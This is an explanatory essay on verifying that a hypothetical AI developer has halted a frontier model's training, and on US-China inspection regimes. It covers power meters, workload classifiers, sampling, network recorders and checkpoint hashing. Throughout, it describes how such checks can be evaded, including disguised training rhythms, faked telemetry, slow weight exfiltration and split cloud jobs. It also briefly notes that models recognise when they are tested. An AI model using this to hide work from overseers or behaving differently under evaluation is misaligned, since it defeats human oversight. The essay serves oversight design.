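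All of this needs only read access and an administrator's help, and investigators of ordinary computer crime already do it routinely. But the logs can't show what Larkfield's software never recorded, or what someone changed before noon, so the team has to compare them with records kept by others. If the scheduler lists a server as idle from 13:52 but a meter on its rack shows close to full power until 16:00, somebody has to explain the difference.

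### Counting the chips

The overseer compares Larkfield's chip declaration of 4 March with invoices, the server makers' delivery notes and the company accountants' asset register. Then the overseer's team counts the servers in the building and opens a random sample to read the serial numbers.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates on-site chip counts as highly feasible within a year, and physical inspections could begin immediately wherever inspectors have access. Tracking chips through records is harder, because millions of AI chips are already in use, apparently without any central register. An overseer could therefore count the chips in one building accurately and still miss those that a subsidiary bought and sent elsewhere.

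Electricity use provides a second count of the chips. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models an AI chip as drawing 250 watts when idle and up to 1,100 watts when busy. At those rates, Larkfield's 100,000 chips would need 25 megawatts when idle and up to 110 megawatts when busy, not counting cooling. The electricity supplier knows how much the site actually uses. If that averages 130 megawatts and cooling accounts for only half of the extra 20, the remaining 10 megawatts could run about 9,000 undeclared chips. The wattages are assumptions for a simulation, so the overseer should replace them with readings from Larkfield's own servers.

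*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on the hidden computation that a given power trace would allow. This limit doesn't depend on the developer's account of what its chips were doing. But power is an imprecise guide to computation. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a chip can achieve anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 90 per cent of its rated speed, depending on the job, the hardware and the skill of the engineers.

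### What 2,000 hidden chips could do

Imagine that Larkfield secretly keeps 2,000 of its 100,000 chips working for 30 days. Nvidia rates its H100 chip at 989 teraFLOP/s, or 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. A well-run job might achieve 40 per cent of that. Thirty days contain about 2.59 million seconds, so the hidden chips could perform:

2,000 × 0.4 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 2.59 × 10^6 ≈ 2 × 10^24 FLOP

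That is about a tenth of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4, which the research group Epoch AI estimates at around 2 × 10^25 FLOP. On Kimpson and colleagues' figures, the hidden chips would draw 2.2 megawatts, or 2 per cent of the busy site's 110. An overseer would struggle to notice this on the main meter. Kimpson and colleagues point out that temperature changes alone can shift a large cluster's throughput by 1 to 2 per cent over a day. Its power use presumably shifts too.

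The hidden chips would be easier to spot if everything else were idle, because they would add 1.7 megawatts to a baseline of 25, or nearly 7 per cent. A complete shutdown is the simplest evidence that nobody is training a model, but it is expensive if the chips also serve customers. An hour's shutdown at the start of the stop might be enough to give the overseer a clean baseline.

The hidden chips would need about four years of pre-training to reach the Frontier Act's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. But Larkfield already has the R7 weights, which it could improve or use with far less compute.

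Suppose a model uses 100 billion weights to process each token, which is a word or part of a word. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so fine-tuning the model on 10 billion tokens would take 6 × 10^21 FLOP. The hidden chips could do that more than 300 times in the month. Running the model takes only about two operations per weight per token, though chips usually work less efficiently at inference. Even at 10 per cent of their rated speed, the chips could generate about 2.5 trillion tokens, enough for more than 80,000 copies of an agent to produce a million tokens each every day. Running the model is the more worrying use because R7 is dangerous for its attacks on other computers.

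The main meter can therefore help rule out a secret frontier pre-training run, but not much else. Meters on each rack would work better, especially if the hidden chips were close together.

### Identifying the running jobs

Larkfield may continue declared work on other models, so most of its chips will be busy and the overseer has to find out what they are running.

A large training run makes a site's power use rise and fall about once a second, because the chips calculate together for most of a second and then slow down while they exchange results. Kimpson and colleagues wrote software that tracks this rhythm as it drifts. In simulated data centres whose operators made no attempt to hide it, the software detected at least 96 per cent of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, using a meter that took two readings a second. They then tested eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only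 extreme variation in the amount of work per step succeeded, concealing training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations. Over a whole day, the software still detected at least 87 per cent of those runs. In small experiments, this method also required 93 to 267 per cent more compute to train an equally good model.

The results are promising for a cheap meter that the developer doesn't control, but they come from simulated data. The software also only had to detect a run that used at least nine-tenths of the site's computing power, while Larkfield's hidden 2 per cent would be one weak rhythm among many. Other equipment with a similar cycle can also cause false alarms.

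Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a classifier that uses nine readings Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use. They trained it on 1,404 runs of ordinary and disguised work, and it distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. On the hardest disguised jobs, of types not in its training data, accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent.

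The classifier also wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the jobs that weren't training. If 98,000 Larkfield chips were only serving customers, it would raise about 3,000 false alarms at once, more than the 2,000 chips the overseer was looking for. Repeated readings might reduce the number of false alarms. A stricter threshold would also reduce it, but the overseer would then miss more real training.

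A cloud provider could use this method on its customers today. A developer that runs its own servers could send false readings, and Rahman and Tajdari say that preventing this would require tamper-resistant hardware. The overseer could instead clamp its own probe around a chip's power cable, as *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes for a single chip. Kimpson and colleagues cite 97 per cent accuracy for a probe of this kind, although some ways of disguising the workload defeat it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) applies the approach to bursts of training hidden in work declared as serving customers. In an afternoon, the overseer might be able to fit probes to a few hundred randomly chosen servers, but it could not fit 100,000.

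Even a perfect classifier wouldn't be enough, because Larkfield is allowed to train models other than R7. R7 is also an RL run, and its mix of training and inference may be harder to recognise than ordinary training. To identify a model, the overseer has to compare the weights that a job has loaded with R7's, or re-run part of the job. For a re-run, Larkfield supplies the code, the data and two successive checkpoints. The overseer repeats the steps between them on a machine that both sides trust and checks whether the first checkpoint leads to the second. The overseer has to allow some margin, because rounding differences between chips can slightly change the result of an honest job.

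The overseer also has to watch for permitted jobs that are declared as using more chips than they need. Suppose Larkfield declares a job on 10,000 chips and runs them at 30 per cent of their rated speed. If a competent team could have reached 40 per cent, the job needed only 7,500 chips, and the other 2,500 might have been used for something else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore proposes comparing declared jobs with the best efficiency that similar jobs achieve and treating unexplained slowness as a warning, though an honest but badly run job would also look suspicious.

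### How many checks are enough

No overseer can examine every job this closely, so it has to sample. If 1 per cent of Larkfield's jobs are prohibited, an overseer that checks 300 at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only 0.1 per cent are prohibited, the chance falls to 26 per cent (1 − 0.999^300), and the overseer needs about 3,000 checks to get back to 95 per cent. As a rule of thumb, the number of checks needed for a 95 per cent chance is three divided by the smallest share of prohibited jobs the overseer wants to be able to detect.

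This arithmetic assumes that every check gives the right answer. In Rahman and Tajdari's worst result, checks recognised only 43 per cent of prohibited jobs. At that rate, if 1 per cent of jobs are prohibited, 300 checks have a 73 per cent chance of finding at least one.

What the overseer samples matters even more. A secret run won't appear on Larkfield's list of declared jobs, and on a complete list it might be one entry in 10,000. The overseer should instead pick chips at random from the physical inventory, at random moments, and find out what each one is doing. The 2,000 hidden chips are 2 per cent of the total, so 300 such checks would have a 99.8 per cent chance of hitting at least one. This would detect the run far more reliably than the main power meter could, provided Larkfield gets no warning and the check can recognise R7.

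One check that finds R7 running proves a breach, but checks that find nothing only limit how large a breach could be. If 300 checks find nothing, the overseer can say with 95 per cent confidence only that less than about 1 per cent of chip time went to R7. One per cent of Larkfield's chips could perform about 10^24 FLOP in a month. More checks would lower the 1 per cent limit but never to zero, and the checks cover only chips in the inventory.

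A developer that wants to cheat will also choose the route the overseer has checked least. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore judges a verification system by its weakest part. After 3,000 clean checks at the main site, the overseer would learn more from a day examining Larkfield's cloud accounts than from another 3,000 checks at the site.

### Network traffic

The order bans R7 from making any network request, so the overseer needs its own recorder on every link out of the building. The recorders show the destination, time and volume of traffic even when encryption hides the contents. A DNS lookup from a server that should be running text-only tests would be a breach, and steady traffic to an unfamiliar data centre would need an explanation. Commercial equipment can already do this. The overseer also needs Larkfield's network plans, and someone has to walk through the building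 looking for links that aren't on them, because the method fails if any link goes unrecorded.

Monitoring traffic volume is a less reliable way to detect the theft of a checkpoint. Sending a two-terabyte file at 10 gigabits a second takes 27 minutes, and the burst might stand out. Sending it over 30 days takes only about 6 megabits a second, which would go unnoticed in a busy site's traffic. Disconnecting the storage that holds R7 from all outside networks is safer.

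Inspectors can also use data traffic inside the building to distinguish training a model from serving customers. Chips training one model together exchange huge amounts of data, while chips generating text can work in small groups with little traffic between them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes dividing chips into pods of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones between pods. A pod could still serve customers, but a large training run across many pods would be too slow to be practical. Inspectors could confirm the arrangement by examining the cables and installing cameras, without reading any code.

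Pods would need specialised networking equipment but no new chips. They might hamper models that handle images or video, and they wouldn't prevent fine-tuning small enough to run inside one pod. The overseer at Larkfield could require them only for chips declared for inference, because the order lets other models keep training.

### Accounting for checkpoints

A checkpoint takes up so little space that the overseer can't search for copies as it would for chips. The overseer can still test whether Larkfield's list of checkpoints is complete. For example, if R7's software saved a checkpoint every 500 steps and the logs end at step 20,300, there should be 40 regular checkpoints, plus one if the software saved another at shutdown. If Larkfield declares only 38, someone has deleted or moved the others. The overseer should be able to tell from the storage logs whether they were deleted or moved,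 and whether this happened before the order.

The team then hashes every declared checkpoint and repeats this at unannounced times to see whether anyone has changed one. It checks the access logs to see who opened each file and from which machine. Searching for undeclared files of about the right size may also turn up copies that someone made carelessly. The team can do all of this today if it can read the whole storage system. These checks will not find a copy that left the building before noon on 1 March. To find one, the overseer depends on older network records, if Larkfield kept them, and on people who know what happened.

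### Interviews and informants

If Larkfield secretly carried on with R7, some of its staff would probably notice, because a frontier model involves a lot of people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts 287 contributors named in OpenAI's paper on GPT-4, 529 in Meta's on Llama 3 and 1,254 in Google's on Gemini. These lists probably leave out many of the technicians who maintain the data centres.

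The interviewers should begin with whoever was on call on 1 March and ask each person the same questions separately. When did R7 stop, and who stopped it? What ran on those chips next? Has anyone asked you to rename a job or move a file? The team can then compare the answers with the logs it copied at noon. It can also show employees the parts of Larkfield's declaration that concern their own work, because a technician may not realise anything is wrong until she sees her row of servers listed as idle.

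Whistleblowers need a safe way to come forward. An anonymous web form may not be enough if the developer monitors its employees' devices. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that the developer send relevant staff in turn to an office that the overseer secures. Each visit would last the same amount of time, so that an informant's visit looks like everyone else's.

Scher also proposes that five or more employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no prohibited work is going on. He compares this to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, under which American chief executives certify their companies' accounts and risk criminal penalties if they lie. He concedes that such statements would not work against a highly competent cheat. But they take little effort, and someone who would keep quiet about a violation may still refuse to sign a false statement.

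Overseers can use all these methods now, but nobody knows how well they would work against a small, loyal group whose members each know only part of the plan. Such a group could get smaller as AI systems do more of the engineering.

### Work moved elsewhere

The order also covers rented machines, affiliates and contractors. To trace them, the overseer needs Larkfield's cloud bills, electricity contracts and records of bank payments, and it should get usage records directly from the cloud providers. This works today for known suppliers if a court or statute can compel them to answer, or if Larkfield has authorised them in advance to do so. It works less well if Larkfield splits a job among several providers, because each would have to recognise its own small part as training.

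Undeclared data centres are much harder to find. Satellite images can reveal new buildings and power lines but are unlikely to show whether a data centre contains AI chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers the extreme case of a state hiding "dark compute" on the seabed, and notes that it is unclear whether anyone could build such a site large enough for frontier training. Few companies have experience building underwater, and hiring one would increase the number of people who could reveal the site. Ordinary data centres also depend on outsiders, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes cooling technicians and hardware vendors among the people investigators could interview.

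Governments can also use their intelligence services to intercept communications, recruit informants, and look for unexplained chip rentals or hiring. Scher ranks this just behind whistleblowers as a way to find covert projects. Nuclear inspection offers some support for this, since the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services rather than through its own work.

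Intelligence is harder to use against a domestic company. In the United States, officials would generally need a court order to intercept Larkfield's communications, and an intelligence agency might refuse to let the overseer reveal the source of a tip. The overseer should therefore use tips mainly to decide which building or account to search, and rely on what the search finds.

### Why research leaves fewer traces

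The Larkfield order doesn't ban research, which would be much harder to check than a training run. Training R7 took many chips for a long time, and that leaves records in the job scheduler, the electricity bills and the storage system. A researcher may need only some code and a few chips for an afternoon to improve R7's training method. Eight chips are 0.008 per cent of Larkfield's total. Even if they ran all month, the overseer would need more than 37,000 random checks for a 95 per cent chance of catching one of them. An AI model can also do research through inference that looks much like ordinary customer use.

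Scher lists 28 mechanisms that might help with research restrictions, and 12 of them concern organisations that have declared themselves to the overseer. For example, researchers could register their plans in advance, as Larkfield must register its safety tests. AI software could review all of a developer's code and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. But the overseer would have to be sure that the software had reviewed all the code and that nobody had written code to fool it.

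It may be more practical to catch the developer when it tries to use the results of secret research. The overseer can review the code for every large permitted run and look for methods that nobody has declared or published. An unexplained jump in a model's abilities could also be a clue, though Scher treats it only as a reason to investigate further. Either approach might prevent the large run, but the developer would already know the method. Researchers also tend to write down their ideas and experiments, so investigators with a search warrant may find written evidence.

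### Tools that need new hardware

Some better tools would make overseers less dependent on a developer's cooperation, but nobody has yet built them to the necessary standard.

| Tool | What it would add | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that sign their own logs | A record of the weights, code and data that each chip used | Chips that are secure against their owners |
| Taps between chips | A sample of the data they exchange, to compare with declared jobs | Redesigned equipment around the chips, and a way to read encrypted data |
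| A sealed box with a secure processor beside the chip | Monitoring or blocking of prohibited jobs on existing chips | A design that both sides trust, then mass production |
| Sensors on every chip | Far smaller errors than a site meter | Suitable sensors, possibly by the million, and tests in real data centres |
| A jointly secured computing cluster | Re-runs of declared jobs without leaks | The cluster itself, and better tests for faked results |
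| Chips that report their location | Warning that a chip has moved, without a visit | Secret keys that the owner can't extract |

Some Nvidia chips already have security features that could support signed logs, but researchers with small budgets have broken similar protections at several leading companies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calculates that replacing the chips with 4 million new H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

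*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (late 2024) estimated that secure location reports from chips were at least two years away. Developing a sealed box for existing chips might take one to two years, and producing and installing it about another year. In June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari still had to assume that some protection of this kind would exist. In the meantime, inspectors can often make up for missing technology with better access. For example, an inspector in the data hall can check chips against a list of serial numbers, without relying on the chips to report their location.

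### What a certificate should say

Nobody can yet confirm an unqualified claim that Larkfield has stopped, so an honest certificate would split the claim into parts and give a confidence level for each. After 30 days, it might read as follows.

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Scope | R7 and its checkpoints, as the order defines them; 100,000 declared chips at one site; three declared cloud accounts |
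| Period | 14:00 UTC on 1 March to 14:00 UTC on 31 March. The certificate expires on 7 April, or earlier if Larkfield withdraws access. |
| Methods | The overseer copied the logs at noon on 1 March, obtained electricity and cloud records, read serial numbers in 600 random servers, checked random chips at random times on 3,000 occasions, hashed 41 checkpoints every week and interviewed 60 employees in private, half of them chosen at random. |
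| End of R7 | R7 ended at 13:52 UTC on 1 March. Confidence is high, because the logs, power readings and witnesses agree. |
| Use of R7 on declared chips | No check found any. If the checks recognise R7 reliably, the overseer is 95 per cent confident that it used less than 0.1 per cent of chip time, or about 10^23 FLOP. |
| Use of R7 elsewhere | The cloud records and interviews revealed none. Confidence is low. |
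| Not checked | Copies made before noon on 1 March; undeclared sites; research on R7's methods; the content of customers' traffic. Larkfield refused two requests, which the attached log describes. |

The overseer reports low confidence in a row to show the authority where the evidence is thin, not to accuse Larkfield. The authority can then decide whether to pay for more work. If the overseer finds something ambiguous, such as a server that used too much power one night, it should ask Larkfield for an explanation before certifying that period. If the explanation doesn't hold up, the overseer can investigate that server, demand closer monitoring or ask the authority to have the chips switched off during the investigation.

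Larkfield will probably want to quote the row about the end of R7 and leave out the last row, so the overseer should publish the whole certificate itself.

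## When rival states inspect each other

If the United States stopped R7, a Chinese laboratory could continue similar work. Chinese officials considering stopping a project would likewise worry that Larkfield would continue its own. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that holding back makes sense for one side only if it is reasonably sure the other is doing the same. Each government would therefore want people it trusts to inspect the other's laboratories from the inside, and those inspectors would answer to a competitor.

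### Without a shared court

Larkfield can ask a judge to settle a dispute with its overseer, but the United States and China have no judge in common. The International Court of Justice hears a case between states only if both accept its jurisdiction, and neither country has accepted it for disputes in general. Either can veto action by the UN Security Council. If Chinese inspectors accused Larkfield of restarting R7 and Washington denied it, each government would decide for itself who was right. China's most practical remedy would be to restart its own projects.

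The INF Treaty ended after a dispute of this kind. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so the Americans had no right to examine the missile, and they were reluctant to reveal the intelligence behind the charge. Russia denied the charge, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

Inspectors also risk being treated as spies, and some may be spies. According to Pharmaceutical Technology, a German trade association said that many German drug inspectors were refusing to visit drug factories in China after it tightened its anti-espionage rules, although China had arrested no Western pharmaceutical inspector. AI inspectors would need immunity from arrest, which the INF Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention gave their inspectors.

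The evidence doesn't have to be perfect for a stop to hold. Each side would keep its checkpoints and could resume work within hours, so a side that cheated would gain a lead only about as long as the time it went undetected. Cheating may not be worth the risk of exposure for a week's lead, though it might be for a lead of six months.

### The whole-lab inspection proposal

In late July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow frontier AI development. Sceptics reply that the technology to verify a slowdown without exposing secrets is years away. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers on 5 August 2026, argues that governments don't need that technology if they let human inspectors see the secrets.

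Under this proposal, which the commentary calls whole-lab inspection, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's frontier AI companies. They could enter offices and data centres, examine the hardware and question staff. They would also have read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and telemetry from the chips. The commentary compares this access to that of a company's head of information security, but without the power to operate anything. According to the commentary, most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of their experiments, so a company could open its records largely by granting permissions. AI agents could search the records and report possible violations to the inspectors.

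AI Frontiers claims that inspectors could use this access to enforce quite detailed limits.

- **AI systems doing AI research.** Inspectors would start with the jobs that use the most compute and check whether they are meant to make models more capable. They could limit how long agents work without a human and how much compute goes to internal inference. They could also prevent AI systems from starting training runs or approving releases.
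- **Post-training,** which is the training, including RL, that follows pre-training. Inspectors would measure how much a model had improved and could block its release, or the training environments that produced it. They could allow training only in listed fields, such as safety or medicine.
- **Equipment.** Inspectors could confirm that a data centre had been refitted for inference only and that its emergency shutdown worked.

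The commentary expects inspections like these to be enough for many years of delay, while engineers develop better tools.

### What inspectors could miss

For a large run at a known site, the claim is convincing. Inspectors with this much access could compare the job scheduler's logs, the electricity meter readings and the staff's accounts, and Larkfield would have trouble falsifying all three consistently.

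The detailed limits would be harder to enforce, partly because there is so much to read. If Larkfield had 3,000 employees who each sent 40 messages a day, inspectors would have 120,000 messages to read daily. An inspector who spent ten seconds on each could read 2,880 in eight hours, so the messages alone would take about 42 inspectors. AI agents could do the reading, but China wouldn't trust an agent that Larkfield supplied, and Larkfield wouldn't want a Chinese one on its network. The two sides could install a model with published weights on an isolated machine and each plant some fake violations to see whether it found them.

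Inspectors might also see everything and still disagree about what it meant. Scher points out that researchers can't reliably predict how changes in training will affect a model's abilities, and that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A ban on "large" gains in capability would therefore lead to disputes that nobody had the authority to settle. Limits on the number of chips per job, or on the hours an agent may run unattended, would be less open to dispute.

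The biggest difference from domestic oversight is that the government may be helping the company to cheat. It could provide a secret building and threaten to prosecute anyone who talked. Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, but considers secret data centres the hardest problem. AI Frontiers proposes looking for them by auditing the few companies that make advanced chips, comparing their sales with the chips each side declares, and checking satellite images and electricity use. These checks might expose a very large project, but if the two countries had 10 million AI chips and the records accounted for 99 per cent of them, the missing 100,000 would be enough to fill Larkfield's data centre. Either government might also refuse to open a classified site, which would be a warning to the other side but would not show it what was inside.

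Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the AI security company Gladstone AI, told Liron Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that the technology to reliably confirm a Chinese stop does not yet exist. He expects Trump to negotiate directly with Xi after an AI disaster, because he thinks the US Senate would never ratify a treaty. Trump would then have to make sure that China stopped. Harris is right about the technology if the agreement has to rule out a secret project. Whole-lab inspection is better suited to the narrower question of whether the known laboratories have stopped.

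### Would the secrets leak anyway?

AI Frontiers concedes that inspectors would learn trade secrets but says this would change little, because those secrets are already hard to protect. Employees move between companies, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on internal chat. Foreign states can bribe or coerce insiders, hack company networks and plant spyware in the hardware supply chain.

There is some evidence that rivals already obtain AI secrets without inspections. In April 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that foreign entities, mainly in China, were systematically extracting American frontier models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing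 model weights. But Kratsios also said that the extractors could not reproduce the models' full capabilities. An inspector would probably learn more than a spy, who usually gets only fragments, because the inspector would see the code and the results and have an engineer to explain them.

The timing of a leak also matters. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) accepts that Chinese researchers would probably discover most American technical secrets eventually, but argues that a lead of even a few months could be important, especially if progress speeds up. Neither side could openly use its inspectors' findings in a large run until the stop ended, but the side that had been behind would then gain more from them.

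The commentary also says that a state could respond to a refusal by sabotaging chip suppliers or hacking the other side's training runs. A government that expected this would hesitate to show foreign inspectors how its data centres work.

AI Frontiers cites nuclear arms control as a precedent, since American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases for more than two decades and counted warheads. But the hosts could keep the warheads covered during the count, and neither side handed over its warhead designs. The precedent therefore supports letting a rival count chips much more than letting it read code.

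Managed access could protect some of the code but would leave more questions unanswered. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* argues that AI makes this problem worse, because better analysis helps inspectors catch violations but also lets them infer secrets from data that seemed harmless.

### Why both might agree, or refuse

According to AI Frontiers, the United States and China don't have to trust each other because they face the same dangers. Mass unemployment, terrorists with powerful AI or out-of-control AI agents would hurt both countries, whichever one built the system. A race for military dominance could also lead to sabotage and then war. China would have a strong incentive to accept mutual inspections, according to the commentary, if the United States offered them and slowed its own companies.

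Shared danger may not be enough to make rival states accept inspection. War on the Rocks considers a more modest agreement, under which each side would declare large training runs in advance and let the other monitor them. It suggests that both might accept if neither expected a small lead to last. If a large lead could bring a lasting and decisive advantage, the leader would have little reason to take part.

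*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China, as the follower, won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be prepared to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). A common ceiling might suit China better than a freeze because its laboratories could keep working until they reached the ceiling, but the United States would then lose its lead.

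Even governments that want an agreement may disagree about how much inspection is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but War on the Rocks describes both numbers as political judgements about how much doubt to tolerate. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed such inspections.

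### Designs that expose fewer secrets

Other designs would keep a rival's inspectors away from code and messages, but governments would have to wait longer for those designs or accept less detail.

| Design | What outsiders would see | Readiness | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-lab inspection | Nearly everything, including code and messages | Could start soon after an agreement | High at known laboratories |
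| Data-centre monitoring | Chip counts, power use and network traffic | Partly available now | Finds large runs but reveals little about their purpose |
| Devices on or beside chips | A yes-or-no answer about each job | Prototypes, not yet secure against a state | Could identify a model or detect training |
| Inference-only chips | Chip production and sales | Years, while old chips go out of use | Blocks most large-scale training, good or bad |
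| International agency | Whatever the agreement allows | Years, if governments have to create it | Depends on its methods |

Proving that chips are only serving customers would be the most useful kind of data-centre monitoring, but it is the least developed. The essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* says that at least one of three methods would have to work before its author could be confident of substantially slowing hidden training. Operators could prove what the chips were doing for more than 95 per cent of their computation, or wipe the chips' memory every few minutes so that a hidden run kept losing its progress. Inspectors could also recompute outputs closely enough that less than 0.01 per cent of the outputs' capacity could be used to smuggle out hidden data. The author knows of no prototype that reaches any of these levels.

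Companies are developing devices and software to check how AI chips are being used. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) describes software from Lucid Computing that runs in a protected part of the chip and reports only whether the chip is running a particular model or training one. Amodo Design's method re-runs part of a job and compares the results. Neither can find a hidden data centre. China may also refuse to rely on Western devices, since it rebuked Nvidia in 2025 after US lawmakers suggested tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely. A jointly designed device might avoid that objection, but both sides would need to inspect its manufacture.

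Checks on AI chip exports could provide a start. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines ways to confirm where chips are, who uses them and for what. The US government, exporters or accredited auditors would do the checking. Avellar and Grunewald think all of this could be in place in about a year, and suggest that the same methods could later help monitor an international agreement.

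A more drastic design would change the chips themselves. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of a research group propose a "hardwired pause", in which manufacturers would stop making chips suitable for training and instead make chips that can only run approved models. Governments could enforce it through a few suppliers, such as ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. The researchers think the pause could last a decade or more. It would need little access to laboratories, but it couldn't quickly stop a project like R7, because Larkfield already has its chips.

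*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) recommends that the United States speed up work on verification technology now so that it is ready if an agreement becomes necessary. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and describes them as complementary. Combining them is probably the most practical course. The two sides could begin by counting chips and reading meters at declared sites, and let inspectors see code only for questions that could not be answered any other way.

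### An international agency

Chinese officials might distrust an American inspector but accept a Brazilian one, and an international agency could send inspectors from neither country. It could also report only whether a laboratory had complied, and keep the details from the other side.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted the agreement on which Scher based his study of research restrictions. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would also limit the scale of AI training. Representatives of some member countries would staff a technical body to verify compliance, with the aim of locating every cluster of chips above a trivial size. OpenAI's Sam Altman has called for a global body that could coordinate safety measures and even a pause, according to Free Times.

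*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists four models from other fields for a proposed agency. Only one, a body that sets standards and monitors compliance, could verify a stop. The others are a scientific panel like the one on climate change, a scheme for sharing the technology, and a joint research project like the physics laboratory CERN. Sharing the technology might still persuade countries to join a monitoring body. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that the nuclear and chemical weapons inspectorates both help their members with peaceful uses.

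### What nuclear inspectors can do

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, is the main precedent. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and agree to let the agency check their nuclear material. The process normally has four stages.

1. **Declaration.** The state lists its nuclear material and gives the agency design information about its facilities.
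2. **Routine inspection.** Inspectors compare the state's accounts with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to detect any movement of material between visits.
3. **Special inspection.** If the agency can't resolve a doubt from the information it has, it may ask to visit other places. It has very rarely done so.
4. **Referral.** The agency's board, made up of 35 member states, can find that a state has broken its obligations and report it to the Security Council.

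The agency can withdraw technical help or suspend a member's privileges, but it can't close a reactor or punish a government. Stopping a programme takes a decision by the state concerned or pressure from other states.

North Korea showed this in 1993. The year before, it had declared that it separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion. The agency's samples indicated that it had done so several times, and American satellite photographs showed two sites that seemed to hold undeclared waste. In February 1993 Hans Blix, the agency's head, requested a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty. The board referred the case to the Security Council in April. In May, with China abstaining, the council called on North Korea to reconsider and comply but imposed no sanctions.

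North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect, but still didn't allow the special inspection. A 1994 deal with the United States froze its plutonium production, and IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze until North Korea expelled them in 2002. It tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. The inspectors did their job by finding the discrepancy early, but other governments had to decide what to do about it.

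### Where the comparison fails

An AI agency would have even less help from the Security Council, because the United States and China could each veto a resolution against itself. Nuclear safeguards were also designed mainly for states that had given up nuclear weapons. The United States and China let the IAEA inspect only civilian facilities they have offered, so the IAEA has never had to verify that either had stopped making weapons.

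AI also has no material that inspectors can weigh. For plutonium, the agency uses 8 kilograms as the approximate amount needed for a first bomb. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, and that no comparable measurement shows in advance whether an AI system will cause harm. Inspectors can count chips, the nearest equivalent, but the count doesn't show what the chips are doing or how dangerous the result is.

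Nuclear inspectors also usually have more time than AI inspectors would. A state that diverts nuclear material still has to turn it into a weapon, and the agency plans its inspections around estimates of how long that takes, from about a week to a year depending on the material. A laboratory can reload a checkpoint within an hour. A board that met a month after a breach would be too late, so AI inspectors would need permission to alert both governments the same day.

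### US–China talks since September 2026

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but inspection is not on the published agenda. Their 2024 talks in Switzerland went badly. Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side treated American concerns about runaway AI as academic and changed the subject to export controls. That November, both countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Interest in talks revived in 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

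At a summit in Washington in late September, Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents. By China's account, reported in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the next round of talks would be in November. In a speech that month, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He didn't mention verification.

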